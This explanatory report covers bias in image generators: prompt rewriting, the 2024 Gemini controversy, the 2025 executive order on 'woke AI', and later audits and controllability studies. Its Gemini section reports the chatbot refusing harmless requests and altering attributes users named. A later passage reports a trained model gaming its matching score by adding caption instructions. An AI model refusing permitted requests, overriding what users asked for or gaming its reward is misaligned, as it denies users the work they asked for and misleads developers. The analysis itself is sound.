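Rewriting therefore caused some of the stereotyped detail, but the image generators also add much of it. In the three commercial systems, only 33% to 46% of the most distinctive words in the picture descriptions were also among those in the rewritten prompts. The causal test covered only one rewriting model, GPT-5.4 nano, which the researchers chose for GPT-Image-1.5. A product that uses a larger model might add different details.

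### System prompts without rewritten text

A system prompt can affect the picture even if no language model rewrites the user's prompt. Qwen-Image's language model, for example, processes the user's words together with an instruction to describe colours, shapes, textures and positions. This instruction doesn't mention people, but Park and colleagues studied whether such instructions affect who appears in the picture.

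Researchers gave eight generators 1,024 prompts, some naming only an occupation and others adding a demographic attribute, an activity or a long description. A vision-language model labelled ten pictures per prompt. The bias score runs from 0 for an even spread across all categories to 1 for the greatest skew, and it leaves out any attribute named in the prompt. An even spread isn't always a sensible goal, because the age categories include babies even when the prompt names an occupation such as accountant.

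As with BiasIG's tennis players, naming one attribute often increased the skew in another. Prompts for "A female civil engineer" often produced images of white women with blonde hair. When InternVL3 labelled the images, Qwen-Image's ethnicity score rose from 0.725 for prompts that named only an occupation to 0.828 for prompts that added another attribute, and SANA1.5's rose from 0.773 to 0.881. A user who asks for a woman can therefore get less ethnic variety than one who doesn't specify a gender.

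The four generators with newer language models were more skewed on average than the four without, but this doesn't isolate the effect of a system prompt, because the generators differ in many other ways. Removing the system prompt, which is a better test, weakened the link between occupations and gender in the vectors. But the average bias score fell only from 0.902 to 0.890 for Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 for SANA1.5, so most of the skew must come from something other than the system prompt.

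Park and colleagues also tried replacing the default system prompt with a fairness instruction. On plain occupation prompts, one fixed instruction made the skew slightly worse, raising the score from 0.859 to 0.880 for Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.872 for SANA1.5. The instruction could have pushed every picture in the same direction, as the diversity instruction did with Grok-2's CEOs.

The researchers' method, FairPro, has the language model identify stereotypes a prompt might trigger and write a new system prompt to avoid them. It lowered the scores to 0.804 and 0.746. FairPro is meant to vary only what the user left unspecified, and in the published examples, a request for a male art teacher still produced men. The researchers don't report how often the output kept a specified attribute across all their prompts.

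### The case for rewriting

Rewriting exists largely because people write short prompts. A request for "a doctor" gives the generator little to work with, and a language model can add the setting, lighting and composition. When Park and colleagues had a language model rewrite the user's prompt, the CLIP score, which measures how well the picture matches the text, rose from 0.277 to 0.293 for Qwen-Image and from 0.275 to 0.308 for SANA1.5. The bias scores hardly changed, so improving the match does not necessarily reduce bias.

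However, tuning a product to maximise such a score could make stereotypes worse. Alsudais found that CLIP and two other scoring models rated pictures with traditional clothing as better matches for prompts that named a country. GPT-4.1 mini gave them an average of 80.0 out of 100, compared with 74.4 for the other pictures. When Alsudais removed the country from the text used for scoring, GPT-4.1 mini rated the pictures with traditional clothing slightly lower than the others. A developer who relied on these scores might conclude that adding "traditional" to a prompt had improved it.

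Rewriting can also make defaults less skewed without every user having to think about the skew. It costs much less than retraining a generator, and it works when the generator follows explicit descriptions of people better than it varies them on its own. Rewriting was also the most successful of the three methods Friedrich and colleagues tried.

Describing everyone in the scene may keep one person's attributes from spreading to another. In OpenAI's example, a woman plays the violin beside a man with a guitar. Calling the man Asian made the violinist look Asian too, although calling him African did not make her look African. If the rewriting step also specified her ethnicity, the generator might be less likely to copy his. But the user might have wanted her ethnicity left open, and a more detailed prompt gives a weak generator more attributes to mix up.

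### What users can see and switch off in 2026

When a language model calls OpenAI's image tool, the model still automatically revises the prompt to improve performance, according to OpenAI's developer page *Image generation*. Developers can read the new prompt in the "revised_prompt" field. The page lists options for size, quality and format, but none for turning the revision off.

OpenAI's *Image generation*, a longer guide with the same title, explains that developers can also send a prompt directly to an image model. This avoids the main language model, but the prompt may still change. OpenAI's API reference page, *Images*, lists an optional revised prompt among the data returned with a picture.

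According to *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, users can see rewritten prompts through the APIs but not on the web interfaces, and they typically can't disable the rewriting. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a Black woman doctor and gets a white man therefore can't easily tell whether the rewriting step removed those details or the image generator failed to follow them.

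When the WORLDVIEW researchers used Google's Imagen 4 through its API in March 2026, it automatically rewrote prompts, translated them into English and returned the new text. The Gemini API returned no rewritten prompts to Alsudais for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so it is unclear whether that system rewrote the prompts.

Companies can also stop disclosing rewritten prompts. WORLDVIEW was meant to include xAI, which also rewrites prompts, but around March 2026 xAI's API began returning an empty field instead of the rewritten prompt.

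## The Gemini image controversy and its consequences

In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini drew Black and Asian people as German soldiers of 1943 and refused some requests for pictures of white people. Three weeks after launching the image feature, Google stopped Gemini from drawing people. The US government later cited such pictures as a reason for new rules on the AI it buys.

The controversy combined two failures. Some prompts, such as "a 1943 German soldier", named no race, but the historical context left little doubt about it, and Gemini varied the people anyway. Other prompts named a race or gender, and Gemini refused them or reportedly drew someone else. Only refusing or altering a named attribute is a demographic instruction backfiring in the strict sense. ("German" does name a nationality, but users objected to the soldiers' race and gender, which the prompt left to the context.)

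### From launch to pause

Google added image generation to its chatbot, then called Bard, on 1 February, the date of Google's *Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features* (2024). The main announcement, Google's *Bard’s latest updates*, describes a free feature that used a generator called Imagen 2 and worked in English in most countries. It lists limits on violent, offensive and sexual content and filters against pictures of named people. In it, Google promises "wide-ranging visuals" but doesn't mention varying the race or gender of the people in them. On 8 February, Google released the revamped chatbot as Gemini in some parts of the world, according to AFP's *Google rows back AI-image tool after WWII gaffe* (2024).

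The first complaints were about Gemini's images of ordinary people, not historical ones. Crimmins, in *Why Google’s new AI Gemini accused of refusing to acknowledge the existence*, traces them to Debarghya Das, a former Google employee. Das posted pictures of mostly non-white women that Gemini had generated from prompts specifying a nationality, such as "a picture of a Swedish woman". He added that other users might get different results.

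On 20 February, an X user posted Gemini's pictures of a 1943 German soldier. Others asked for Vikings, popes and America's founders. *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024), a Washington Post story republished by the Anchorage Daily News, describes four widely shared pictures generated from the prompt "a portrait of a Founding Father of America". They showed a Native American man in a traditional headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another darker-skinned man, all in colonial clothes.

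Google responded on X on 21 February, admitting "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions" but defending Gemini's drawing of a wide range of people as "generally a good thing", since people around the world use it. Robertson tested the chatbot for The Verge that day and reported the results in *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*. When asked for German soldiers, Gemini refused on a desktop computer, but on a colleague's mobile app it drew what appeared to be a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. For a US senator from the 1800s, it drew people who appeared to include Black and Native American women, although the first woman to serve in the Senate did so in 1922. Its pictures of the Founding Fathers, however, showed almost only white men.

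On the morning of 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people and promised an improved version soon. By then the argument was as much about politics as about the pictures themselves. Elon Musk had called Gemini's errors "racist and anti-civilizational", according to Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024), and the New York Post had put one of the pictures on its front page.

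Nobody counted how often Gemini made these errors. Before the pause, a Washington Post reporter got pictures of white people from prompts that included an engineer, a teacher, a beautiful woman and a gay couple. Some of the disputed pictures were less clearly wrong than the soldiers. The Catholic Church bars women from becoming pope, but the Post noted that several cardinals then considered contenders were Black. It also noted that archaeologists have found evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain.

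### Requests for white people

Reports that Gemini refused to draw white people come from journalists' tests and screenshots on X. Crimmins asked Gemini for images of a white person and a Black person. Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* describes the outlet's own tests and several users' results, and the technology outlet DIGIT reproduces another user's post.

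| Request | For white people | For Black people | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Refused | Refused | Test by Crimmins |
| A person | Refused | Refused, with an offer of pictures celebrating Black people | Test by Fox Business |
| Pictures celebrating the group's achievements | Refused | Supplied | Test by Fox Business |
| A family | Refused | Drawn | User's screenshot |
| A scientist | Refused | Drawn | User's post |
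| A king and queen | Refused | Drawn | User's screenshots |

The two tests that simply asked for a person of a named race both found that Gemini refused requests for Black people as well as white people. Crimmins received the same explanation for both races, that Gemini couldn't create images based solely on race or ethnicity. These refusals are still a backfire, since the user named an attribute and got no image, but they don't single out white people.

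The screenshots suggest unequal treatment, but chance and selective posting could also produce them. If Gemini had randomly refused half of all requests that named a race, a quarter of the users who tried a matched pair would have seen it refuse the white family and draw the Black one. Another quarter would have seen the reverse, but posts showing that result would have been less popular that week. Repeated tests would settle the question, and Fox Business reports that its own gave similar answers each time. However, its clearest contrast involved pictures celebrating a group's achievements. For Black people, Gemini supplied pictures of notable figures such as Maya Angelou and Barack Obama. Google had filters against generating named people, so these were probably existing photographs, and the test may show more about how the chatbot chose what to say than about its image generator.

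Users also complained that Gemini altered their requests, drawing gay couples when they asked for straight ones, and some shared pictures of non-white people that they said came from prompts for a white person. Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race* could not reproduce the wider claims about non-historical prompts and advised some scepticism. The refusals are therefore better documented than the alterations, though it is not known how often either happened.

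### Google's explanation

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the errors on 23 February in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He gave a separate cause for each failure. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people when a user asked for football players or someone walking a dog, but this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model also became much more cautious over time than Google intended, and it refused harmless prompts that it treated as sensitive.

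Raghavan also said that a user who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that, and so should a user who asks for people in a particular historical setting. By this standard, the refusals were errors rather than policy.

The explanation leaves out what the tuning consisted of. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, suggested two possibilities to the Washington Post. Google might have been adding words to users' prompts without showing them, so that "portrait of a chef" became "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". Or Gemini might have generated more pictures than it showed, say ten, and put those with darker-skinned people among the four the user saw.

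Ranking alone is an unlikely explanation for the founder pictures, because it can only choose among pictures that the generator has already drawn. Suppose 5% of Imagen 2's pictures for the founder prompt showed a non-white man. The chance of finding at least four of them in a batch of ten would be

$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{3} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.05^k\, 0.95^{10-k} \approx 0.1\%.$$

Users chose which images to share, so even a rare result could have gone viral. But the content of the images also fits better with the explanation that demographic terms were added to the prompts. Naming a group in a prompt often produces stereotyped dress, as it did in the tests of nationality prompts. A preference for darker skin would not explain the founder's headdress, but it would make sense if the hidden prompt described the founder as Native American.

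Gemini's text replies also suggest that its language model added the word "diverse" to prompts for Imagen 2. When Robertson asked for a senator from the 1800s, the reply described the pictures as featuring "diverse" senators. When Crimmins asked for the Founding Fathers, Gemini offered to depict "a diverse group of individuals" from the American Revolution. If the language model put the same word in its prompts, Imagen 2 was following its instructions correctly. OpenAI had already used broadly similar hidden changes with DALL-E 2. But for Gemini this remains an inference, because its replies to users aren't the prompts it sent to Imagen 2, and Raghavan published none of those prompts.

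Raghavan's account of the refusals is less detailed. He didn't explain what made the model more cautious within three weeks of launch, or why it would treat "a white family" as more sensitive than "a Black family", if it did. He also didn't explain why testing before the launch had missed prompts as obvious as those for popes and the Founding Fathers.

### Repairs and the return of people

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, sent staff a memo on 27 February about Gemini's text and image responses, which Semafor printed in full in *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* (2024). Pichai wrote that some responses had offended users and shown bias. He reported "substantial improvement on a wide range of prompts" after less than a week of repairs, but gave no figures. He also promised new product guidelines, a better launch process and more thorough testing.

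According to MPR News' *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results 'offended our users'* (2024), Pichai pledged to relaunch the feature in the coming weeks. Six months later, on 28 August 2024, Google announced that Gemini would use a newer generator, Imagen 3, to produce images of people again, at first only for paying subscribers.

Because Google also changed the image generator, it is hard to tell which repair worked. In later tests by Friedrich and colleagues, Imagen 3's main fault was too little demographic variety. Google may have taught the system to recognise when variety is wrong, or it may have only weakened the push for variety. Either change would stop the system from depicting America's founders as Black, but only the first would also keep images of football players varied.

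### Political bias, haste or a missing sense of context

Critics on the right took the pictures as evidence of political bias at Google. Senator Lummis's office published a letter asking whether the company would commit to prioritizing factual accuracy over ideological viewpoints when training its models. Gemini's text responses added to the suspicion, including one that equated Musk's influence on society with Hitler's.

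Google chose to vary the people in its pictures, and Jack Krawczyk, who ran the product, defended that choice as consistent with the company's AI principles. The images of soldiers and founders show that the policy went wrong, but they aren't evidence of hostility to white people, since nobody gains politically from images of Black Nazis. Unequal refusals would be better evidence, though they could also arise unintentionally. For example, a safety filter trained on racist texts that often contain the phrase "white people" might flag that phrase.

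Internal records could show intent. Guidelines requiring staff to treat requests for white people as more harmful would strongly support the charge of bias, as would messages showing that managers saw the refusals and approved them. Records showing that the filter was meant to treat all races alike would count against the charge.

In Semafor, the journalist Reed Albergotti attributed the episode to technical errors rather than bias. He argued that Google was rushing to keep up with competitors and made mistakes in the guardrails around a sound model, and that nobody intended it to draw female popes. Pichai's promise of better launch procedures fits this reading. So does the view of Dave Willner, formerly head of trust and safety at OpenAI, who suspected that Google's engineers had too few resources for a delicate problem.

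Haste can explain why the errors reached users, but not why the images showed too few white people, since a random bug would have been as likely to produce too many. Test records would also help show how much haste contributed. It was a large part of the cause if the team never tried historical prompts before launch or ran out of time to fix known errors, but not if the team tested those prompts thoroughly and accepted the results.

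A third reading is that Google had a reasonable aim but applied it without regard to context. One person who shared the soldier pictures wrote that portraying diversity is good in certain cases but that Gemini lacked nuance. Robertson similarly argued that an all-white set of pictures makes historical sense for a German soldier in 1943, but much less for "an American woman".

If this reading is right, other companies with the same aim would make the same mistake, whatever their politics, and some did. About a week after Google's pause, Axios reported that Meta's image generator had drawn Black popes and had included Asian women when asked for people in American colonial times. These were a few informal tests of prompts that named no race, so they are comparable to Gemini's images of soldiers but not to its refusals. (Meta's later trouble depicting an Asian man with a white wife was a different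 problem, since the generator failed to follow an explicit request and the prompt had no historical setting.) In the DoFaiR tests, DALL·E 3 also put too many races into historical scenes, even when the user's prompt contained no diversity phrase.

The best explanation for the historical pictures is that Gemini varied the people in them without accounting for context. This fits Raghavan's account, the word "diverse" in Gemini's replies, and the errors at other companies. It doesn't explain why Gemini refused requests for a picture of a white family, because varying people too readily wouldn't cause a refusal. The public evidence doesn't show whether the refusals came from a political choice or a badly calibrated filter. Someone can also accept that the images of the founders were an engineering mistake and still object to the policy behind them.

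Other commentators questioned how the debate was framed. In a commentary, the Australian Academy of the Humanities described the pictures as technical inaccuracies that conservatives had used as proof of a "woke" agenda. Gilliard (2024), in *The Deeper Problem With Google's Racially Diverse Nazis*, asked whether there is any right way for Google's AI to create fake images of Nazis. A picture with only white soldiers would be more accurate about race but would still be an invented photograph of a real army.

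### The executive order on "woke AI"

The episode became part of US policy on 23 July 2025, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319. Trump said Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), gives as its first example a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, though it doesn't name Gemini. Its second example is "another" model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people while doing so for other races, which closely matches the Fox Business test of Gemini.

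The order attributes the historical pictures to a model "trained to prioritize DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] requirements at the cost of accuracy". Google has described its aim and its error, but not in enough detail to confirm that training was the cause. Both of Mitchell's suggestions involve changes made after training.

The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", and it does not apply to private use. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual prompts truthfully and to prioritise historical accuracy, among other things. "Ideological neutrality" bars models from manipulating responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". It also bars developers from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

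The order makes an exception for visible judgments and lets companies meet the neutrality principle by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or test results. A company that told users about its diversity instruction would therefore have a better defence than one that secretly added the same words to their prompts.

Although pictures prompted the order, its binding rules cover language models, which it defines by their natural-language responses, and it leaves other kinds of AI to later guidance. Neither of its principles clearly covers the everyday failures of image generators. A generator that draws a man for "a woman mover" has not followed the prompt, but the user wasn't asking for factual information and the error needn't reflect any ideology.

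### How agencies implemented it

The White House budget office issued its guidance on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told agencies to put the principles into every new contract for a language model, and into existing ones where feasible. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures and give staff a way to report violations. The memo expires after two years unless the office extends it.

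Companies must supply at least an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model or system card, guidance for users and a way to send feedback. An agency that wants more can ask about system prompts, content filters and bias tests, including tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. A similar test for image requests could pair "a white family" with "a Black family". A company that ran both prompts many times could show whether it refused them equally often.

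For image, voice and multimodal generators, agencies have to use the guidance to shape their demands for documents only "where practicable". Image generators, which caused the controversy, therefore face the weaker requirement. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo in March for letting companies evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the federal government, then softened the language after the industry objected to its drafts. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists the "unbiased AI principles" among the disputed points and names Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the critics. That phrase has mostly disappeared from the final clause, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments, according to *GSA issued an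 AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual prompts accurately and objectively.

The government may still run automated tests on the products it buys for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and it may suspend a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a material change that makes a model's output more biased. Trump's executive order had made companies liable for the cost of removing a model when a contract is terminated for noncompliance, and the GSA capped that liability at 25% of the affected order.

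The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it covers chatbots, agents and other products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It could therefore cover an image tool inside a chatbot but might not cover a standalone image generator. The GSA adopted the clause as a deviation from its existing rules, and formal rulemaking is still to come.

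The Defense Department followed the order more closely. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo of 20 October 2026 that makes compliance with the White House directives mandatory and gives contracting staff templates for enforcing the Unbiased AI Principles. Staff can adapt the templates' wording to the product and its risks. The order remains in force in late 2026, but when a company sells the same chatbot to two agencies, one contract may spell out the principles and the other may mostly omit them.

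### Gemini and ChatGPT in 2026

Google's *Introducing Nano Banana Pro* advertises an image model that uses reasoning and real-world knowledge to produce more accurate pictures, an ability Gemini lacked in 2024. In February 2026, *Nano Banana 2* (Raisinghani, 2026) announced a faster successor with "advanced world knowledge." A generator that can infer who served in the Senate in the 1800s could, in principle, detect when a demographically varied group would be inaccurate. Neither announcement gives results for prompts that involve historical groups or name a race.

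Recent audits using ordinary prompts found the opposite skew from the one that caused the outcry. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, researchers generated 1,600 pictures with each of two models, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, and a classifier labelled more than 96% of the people as white. Some groups did not appear at all in one model's pictures.

*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) used prompts that hint at race through a surname, a place or an occupation, such as "person with the last name Chen", and compared the pictures with US census data. Google's Imagen-4 Fast greatly overrepresented white people, unlike the other models in the study. It underrepresented Black people whenever their census share was above 5%.

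These results make it unlikely that the models add non-white people to every prompt. But neither audit used the 2024 prompts, and the results don't show how the Gemini app handles a request for a Founding Father or a 1943 soldier. Raghavan stressed that the 2024 errors came from the app, not from Google's underlying models, and an app can still rewrite prompts. Under OpenAI's policy of following named attributes, a ChatGPT user who asks for a Black Founding Father should get one. If the user names no race, the image depends on the model's knowledge of history.

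Refusals may be the more persistent problem. Nano Banana 2, Google's newer model, refused many of IMPLICIT-Bench's neutral prompts about race. Dai and colleagues didn't test whether it refuses prompts about some races more often than others, so the question raised by the 2024 screenshots is still open for this model.

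## Whether more specific instructions give more control

When an image model produces the wrong picture, people usually add words to the prompt. "A doctor" becomes "a Black woman doctor", then "a Black woman doctor in her fifties treating a white boy in a modern hospital". The added words give more control only if the model receives them as written, applies each one to the right person, gives each enough weight to override its defaults, and changes nothing else in the picture.

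### What users see when a premise fails

| Premise | What the user sees if it fails | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The words arrive as written | An attribute is missing or altered, often alongside details the user never typed | Read the rewritten prompt, if the product shows it |
| They attach to the right person | The attribute appears on someone else | Ask for each person in a separate picture |
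| They carry enough weight | The model's usual doctor appears | Compare with pictures from "a doctor" |
| Nothing else changes | The right doctor appears in different clothes or a different kind of hospital | Compare prompts that differ only in the demographic word |

The same wrong picture can have several causes, and the remedy depends on the cause. Adding synonyms might help if the generator received "Black woman" and still produced its default image. But if a rewriting step deleted those words, it may delete the synonyms too.

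A long prompt can make the first premise false. CLIP text encoders read at most 77 tokens. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) note in *GenEval 2* that this limit cut off the ends of many rewritten prompts for Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux.1-dev, though the lost text mostly described style. If a user describes the hospital at length and names the doctor's race last, the race could be cut off too, at least from the part of the encoding that CLIP supplies.

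Even without demographic words, people struggle to get a picture they have in mind. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, divide the shortfall into two gaps:

$$r^*_X - r(h) = \underbrace{(r^*_X - r^*_S)}_{\text{what the model can't draw}} + \underbrace{(r^*_S - r(h))}_{\text{what the user can't get it to draw}}$$

Here r measures how well a picture serves the user's goal, r*_X is the score of the best possible picture, r*_S is the score of the best picture this model can produce, and h is the picture the user ends up with. To measure only the second gap, between r*_S and the score of h, the researchers showed people a picture that a generator had made and gave them five attempts to reproduce it with the same generator.

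Across ten generators and 554 pictures, raters found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal picture than the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Rewriting the first prompt without knowing the goal produced more than half as much improvement as the users achieved. Reproducing a whole picture is much harder than getting one attribute right, and the generators date from 2024 or earlier. Still, the gap that matters for a prompt requesting a woman mover is the one between what a generator may be able to draw and what it draws when asked.

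### Two measures of control

Controllability is how reliably an instruction changes what it names and leaves everything else alone, so it takes two numbers to measure. One is the success rate. The other is unrequested change, which can be calculated like the GEP score for clothing, as an average over n features that the user didn't mention:

$$U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \lvert f_{j,\text{named}} - f_{j,\text{reference}} \rvert$$

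Here f_{j,named} is the share of pictures with feature j when the prompt names the attribute, and f_{j,reference} is the share in a comparison set.

Suppose a generator makes 100 pictures for "a Black woman doctor" and 96 of them show a Black woman doctor. Compared with pictures for "a doctor", the share set in village clinics rises from 5% to 65%, the share with patterned headwraps rises from 2% to 42%, and the share with stethoscopes falls from 90% to 88%. The success rate is 96%, but the three features have changed by an average of 34 percentage points. If adding "woman" to a prompt for movers instead has no effect, and the generator draws the same men as before, the success rate is zero even though no other feature has changed.

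The result depends on which features the researcher counts. Choi and colleagues studied cars, laptops and other objects, and found that even the background colour varied with the group the object was for. On their disparity score, background colour differed more by gender (0.475) than by ethnicity (0.379) or age (0.289). A background has no obvious connection with who buys a laptop, so a difference there is clearer evidence of unrequested change than a difference in the laptop's design.

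The choice of reference pictures also matters. If they come from the prompt "a doctor" and mostly show men, some differences will only reflect how the model draws women. When Jiang and colleagues adjust a set of pictures, they aim for a stricter standard, in which a picture of a female physician should look like the female physicians the model already draws when the prompt leaves gender open. Using those pictures as the reference would isolate the effect of naming an attribute in the prompt. But this works only if the model sometimes produces that attribute when the prompt doesn't name it. In 1,000 headshots of healthcare workers from an open prompt, the generator HiDream-O1-Image produced only three of 16 combinations of gender, age and race, all of them young women.

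### How errors add up

A picture with several people can go wrong in many places. If each of n attributes comes out right with probability p, and the errors are independent, the whole picture is right with probability

$$P = p^n.$$

A prompt that gives two attributes for each of four people specifies eight attributes. If the model gets each attribute right 90% of the time, all eight are right in 0.9⁸ = 43% of pictures. At 98% per attribute, all eight are right in 85% of pictures.

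Errors in one picture are often related, since dominance can make everyone's race wrong at once. At the lower rate, the share of pictures that are entirely right could range from 20%, if no two errors fell in the same picture, to 90%, if all the errors fell in the same pictures.

Kamath and colleagues measured this effect with animals and objects. Their 800 prompts each combine three to ten elements, such as objects, colours, numbers and positions ("three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five). For half of the benchmark, people checked each element in the pictures. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 84.4% of the elements right, but it got every element right for only 31.0% of the prompts. The figures for Qwen-Image were 82.0% and 26.8%.

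If errors were independent and all elements equally difficult, Gemini's 84.4% accuracy per element would mean it got every element right in about 36% of prompts. The actual figure is probably lower because some elements are much harder than others. Qwen-Image, for example, drew the right object 99% of the time but put objects in the right position only 60% of the time. Still assuming independent errors, it would get both right in 59% of pictures, compared with 63% if each had the average of those two rates.

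More detail can help with each attribute and still make a fully correct picture less likely, because a longer description gives the generator more to get wrong. When a language model expanded the benchmark's prompts, Flux.1-dev's success rate rose from 67.0% to 80.4% for single elements and from 15.3% to 29.5% for whole prompts. But Kamath and colleagues checked those pictures only against the short original prompts, not the added details. In *The Intricate Dance of Prompt Complexity, Quality, Diversity, and Consistency*, Zhang, Courville and colleagues (2025) compared pictures with the prompts that had produced them and found that the match got worse as the prompts became more detailed.

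Users can still benefit from naming every attribute they care about. Suppose someone wants eight attributes but names only two. If the model gets each named attribute right 85% of the time and each of the other six right half the time, all eight are right in 1.1% of pictures (0.85² × 0.5⁶). If the user names all eight and the model gets each right 90% of the time, that rises to 43%. Extra detail hurts when the user would have accepted the picture without it.

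### Naming attributes in headshots and group photos

In September 2026, Jiang and colleagues reported how well three generators follow prompts that name a person's gender, age and race together. They used prompts for headshots, such as "a young Asian woman working in medicine or healthcare", covering two genders, two ages and four racial groups. GPT-5.5 labelled 1,000 pictures from each generator. All three labels matched the request in 97.4% of HiDream's pictures.

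The researchers conclude that naming works well for gender and age. Almost all the mismatches involved race, especially when the prompt asked for a Hispanic or Latino person. GPT-5.5 labelled the person Asian in 46.9% of those pictures from Flux-2-dev, 22.4% from Qwen-Image-2512 and 12.7% from HiDream. (HiDream's two figures don't quite fit together. If a quarter of the prompts asked for Hispanic people, 12.7% of them would be 3.2% of all the pictures, more than the 2.6% that failed in total.)

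These mismatches could come from the generator or the annotator. The annotator, GPT-5.5, had to choose one of four racial groups even for an ambiguous face, and many Latino people could pass for another group. The differences between generators must come from the pictures, because the annotator was the same. But they don't show that Flux is the least accurate, because the other generators may have drawn more stereotyped faces, which are easier to label.

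The high success rate for headshots didn't carry over to pictures of three people. One prompt asked for two women and one man, with one person white, one Black and one Asian, and two young and one older. HiDream met such requests in only 21.9% of pictures. If it had drawn each person correctly as often as in the headshots, the rate would have been about 0.974³ = 92%, so errors adding up across three people can't explain the drop. The generator also had to draw the right number of people and assign attributes to each, since the prompts gave only totals for the group. Another 40.5% of the pictures showed one of the other seven combinations in the test, so many failures were close to the request.

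In a text task from the same study, naming the target worked badly. GPT-5.5 had to invent a patient whose ZIP code fell in a given quarter of a US index of social vulnerability. The ZIP code was in the right quarter in 35.6% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. Naming a random county instead, without mentioning the index, produced a much better balanced set of patients. A model can't reliably follow a specific instruction if it can't identify which places fit.

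### One picture and a whole set

Some users want one correct picture, and others want a varied set, such as twenty doctors for a hospital website. The same words can help the first and hinder the second. *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025) compares six pictures from each long prompt with six from its first sentence or first three sentences. In every model tested, the longer prompts produced less varied pictures. In terms of entropy, a measure of unpredictability,

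$$H(X \mid \text{short prompt, detail}) \le H(X \mid \text{short prompt}),$$

where X is the picture. Much of this loss is what the user asked for, since naming the lighting should stop the lighting from varying. It becomes a problem if the doctors' faces also become more alike.

A single instruction to vary people at random doesn't solve this. Jiang and colleagues told HiDream to choose one of the 16 combinations at random for each headshot, with equal probability. In 1,000 pictures, it produced only five of the combinations, all women and none of them white. When a program made the random choice and named the result in the prompt, all 16 appeared.

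Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, use the same principle in a method they call target-based prompting. The user first chooses a target mix, such as equal shares of light, medium and dark skin, or real employment statistics that a language model looks up. The program then divides the pictures among separate prompts, such as "a doctor with dark skin", in those proportions. The researchers measured the remaining error as

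$$\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2,$$

where p_i is the share of pictures showing skin-tone group i and q_i is its target share. Across 30 occupations, the average error of their main generator, a version of Stable Diffusion, fell from 0.129 to 0.030. In high-status occupations, the most common skin type, a light one, fell from 69% of pictures to 27%.

When the researchers tested ENTIGEN's approach on the same generator, the error rose to 0.378 because 77% to 93% of the people had dark skin. Nizam and Davis explain that captions seldom mention light skin, so "dark skin" changes a picture strongly and "light skin" hardly changes it. Their own method still has some of the same problem because it also relies on the phrase "light skin". That may be why its largest remaining error was in low-status occupations, where the default skin tone was darkest. The study measured control over skin tone but didn't check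 whether the skin-tone words also changed clothing or settings.

T-DIG, the October 2026 method that plans a whole set of pictures at once, lets users set how strongly the pictures vary, but not the proportions of each demographic group. A user can ask for people of different ethnicities and still get one Black person in sixteen. All the pictures in a set start from the same noise, so the differences between them come from the prompts.

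T-DIG's training also shows how hard it is to vary one thing alone. Khanuja and colleagues first rewarded the language model only for variety, and the pictures stopped matching the user's prompt. After they added a penalty for mismatches, the model wrote prompts averaging 123 words, which introduced changes nobody had requested. Limiting the length cut the average to 34 words, but the model then began adding instructions to show the user's prompt as a caption inside the picture, which raised the matching score. The final version also penalises pictures that people would like less. The researchers warn that requests to vary ethnicity or gender could still produce stereotyped depictions, which T-DIG itself does not filter out.

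### Which remedy repairs which premise

| Remedy | What it repairs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the rewritten prompt and letting users edit it | Words lost or added before generation | The generator misplaces or ignores the words |
| A layout or a separate prompt for each region | Attributes on the wrong person | A strong default within a region |
| Reference images | Words with too little weight | Features mix between people |
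| Editing after generation | A missing attribute or an unwanted detail | The edit changes something that was right |
| Selecting among several pictures | Failures that happen only sometimes | Failures that happen every time |

Showing users the rewritten prompt is the easiest remedy, and it lets them see whether they need a different one. In one of the expansions that Park and colleagues publish, a neutral prompt became a description of a woman ("She is standing up"). A user who sees that can change the pronoun before generating anything. WORLDVIEW found that rewriting adds national clichés, which is another reason to show the text.

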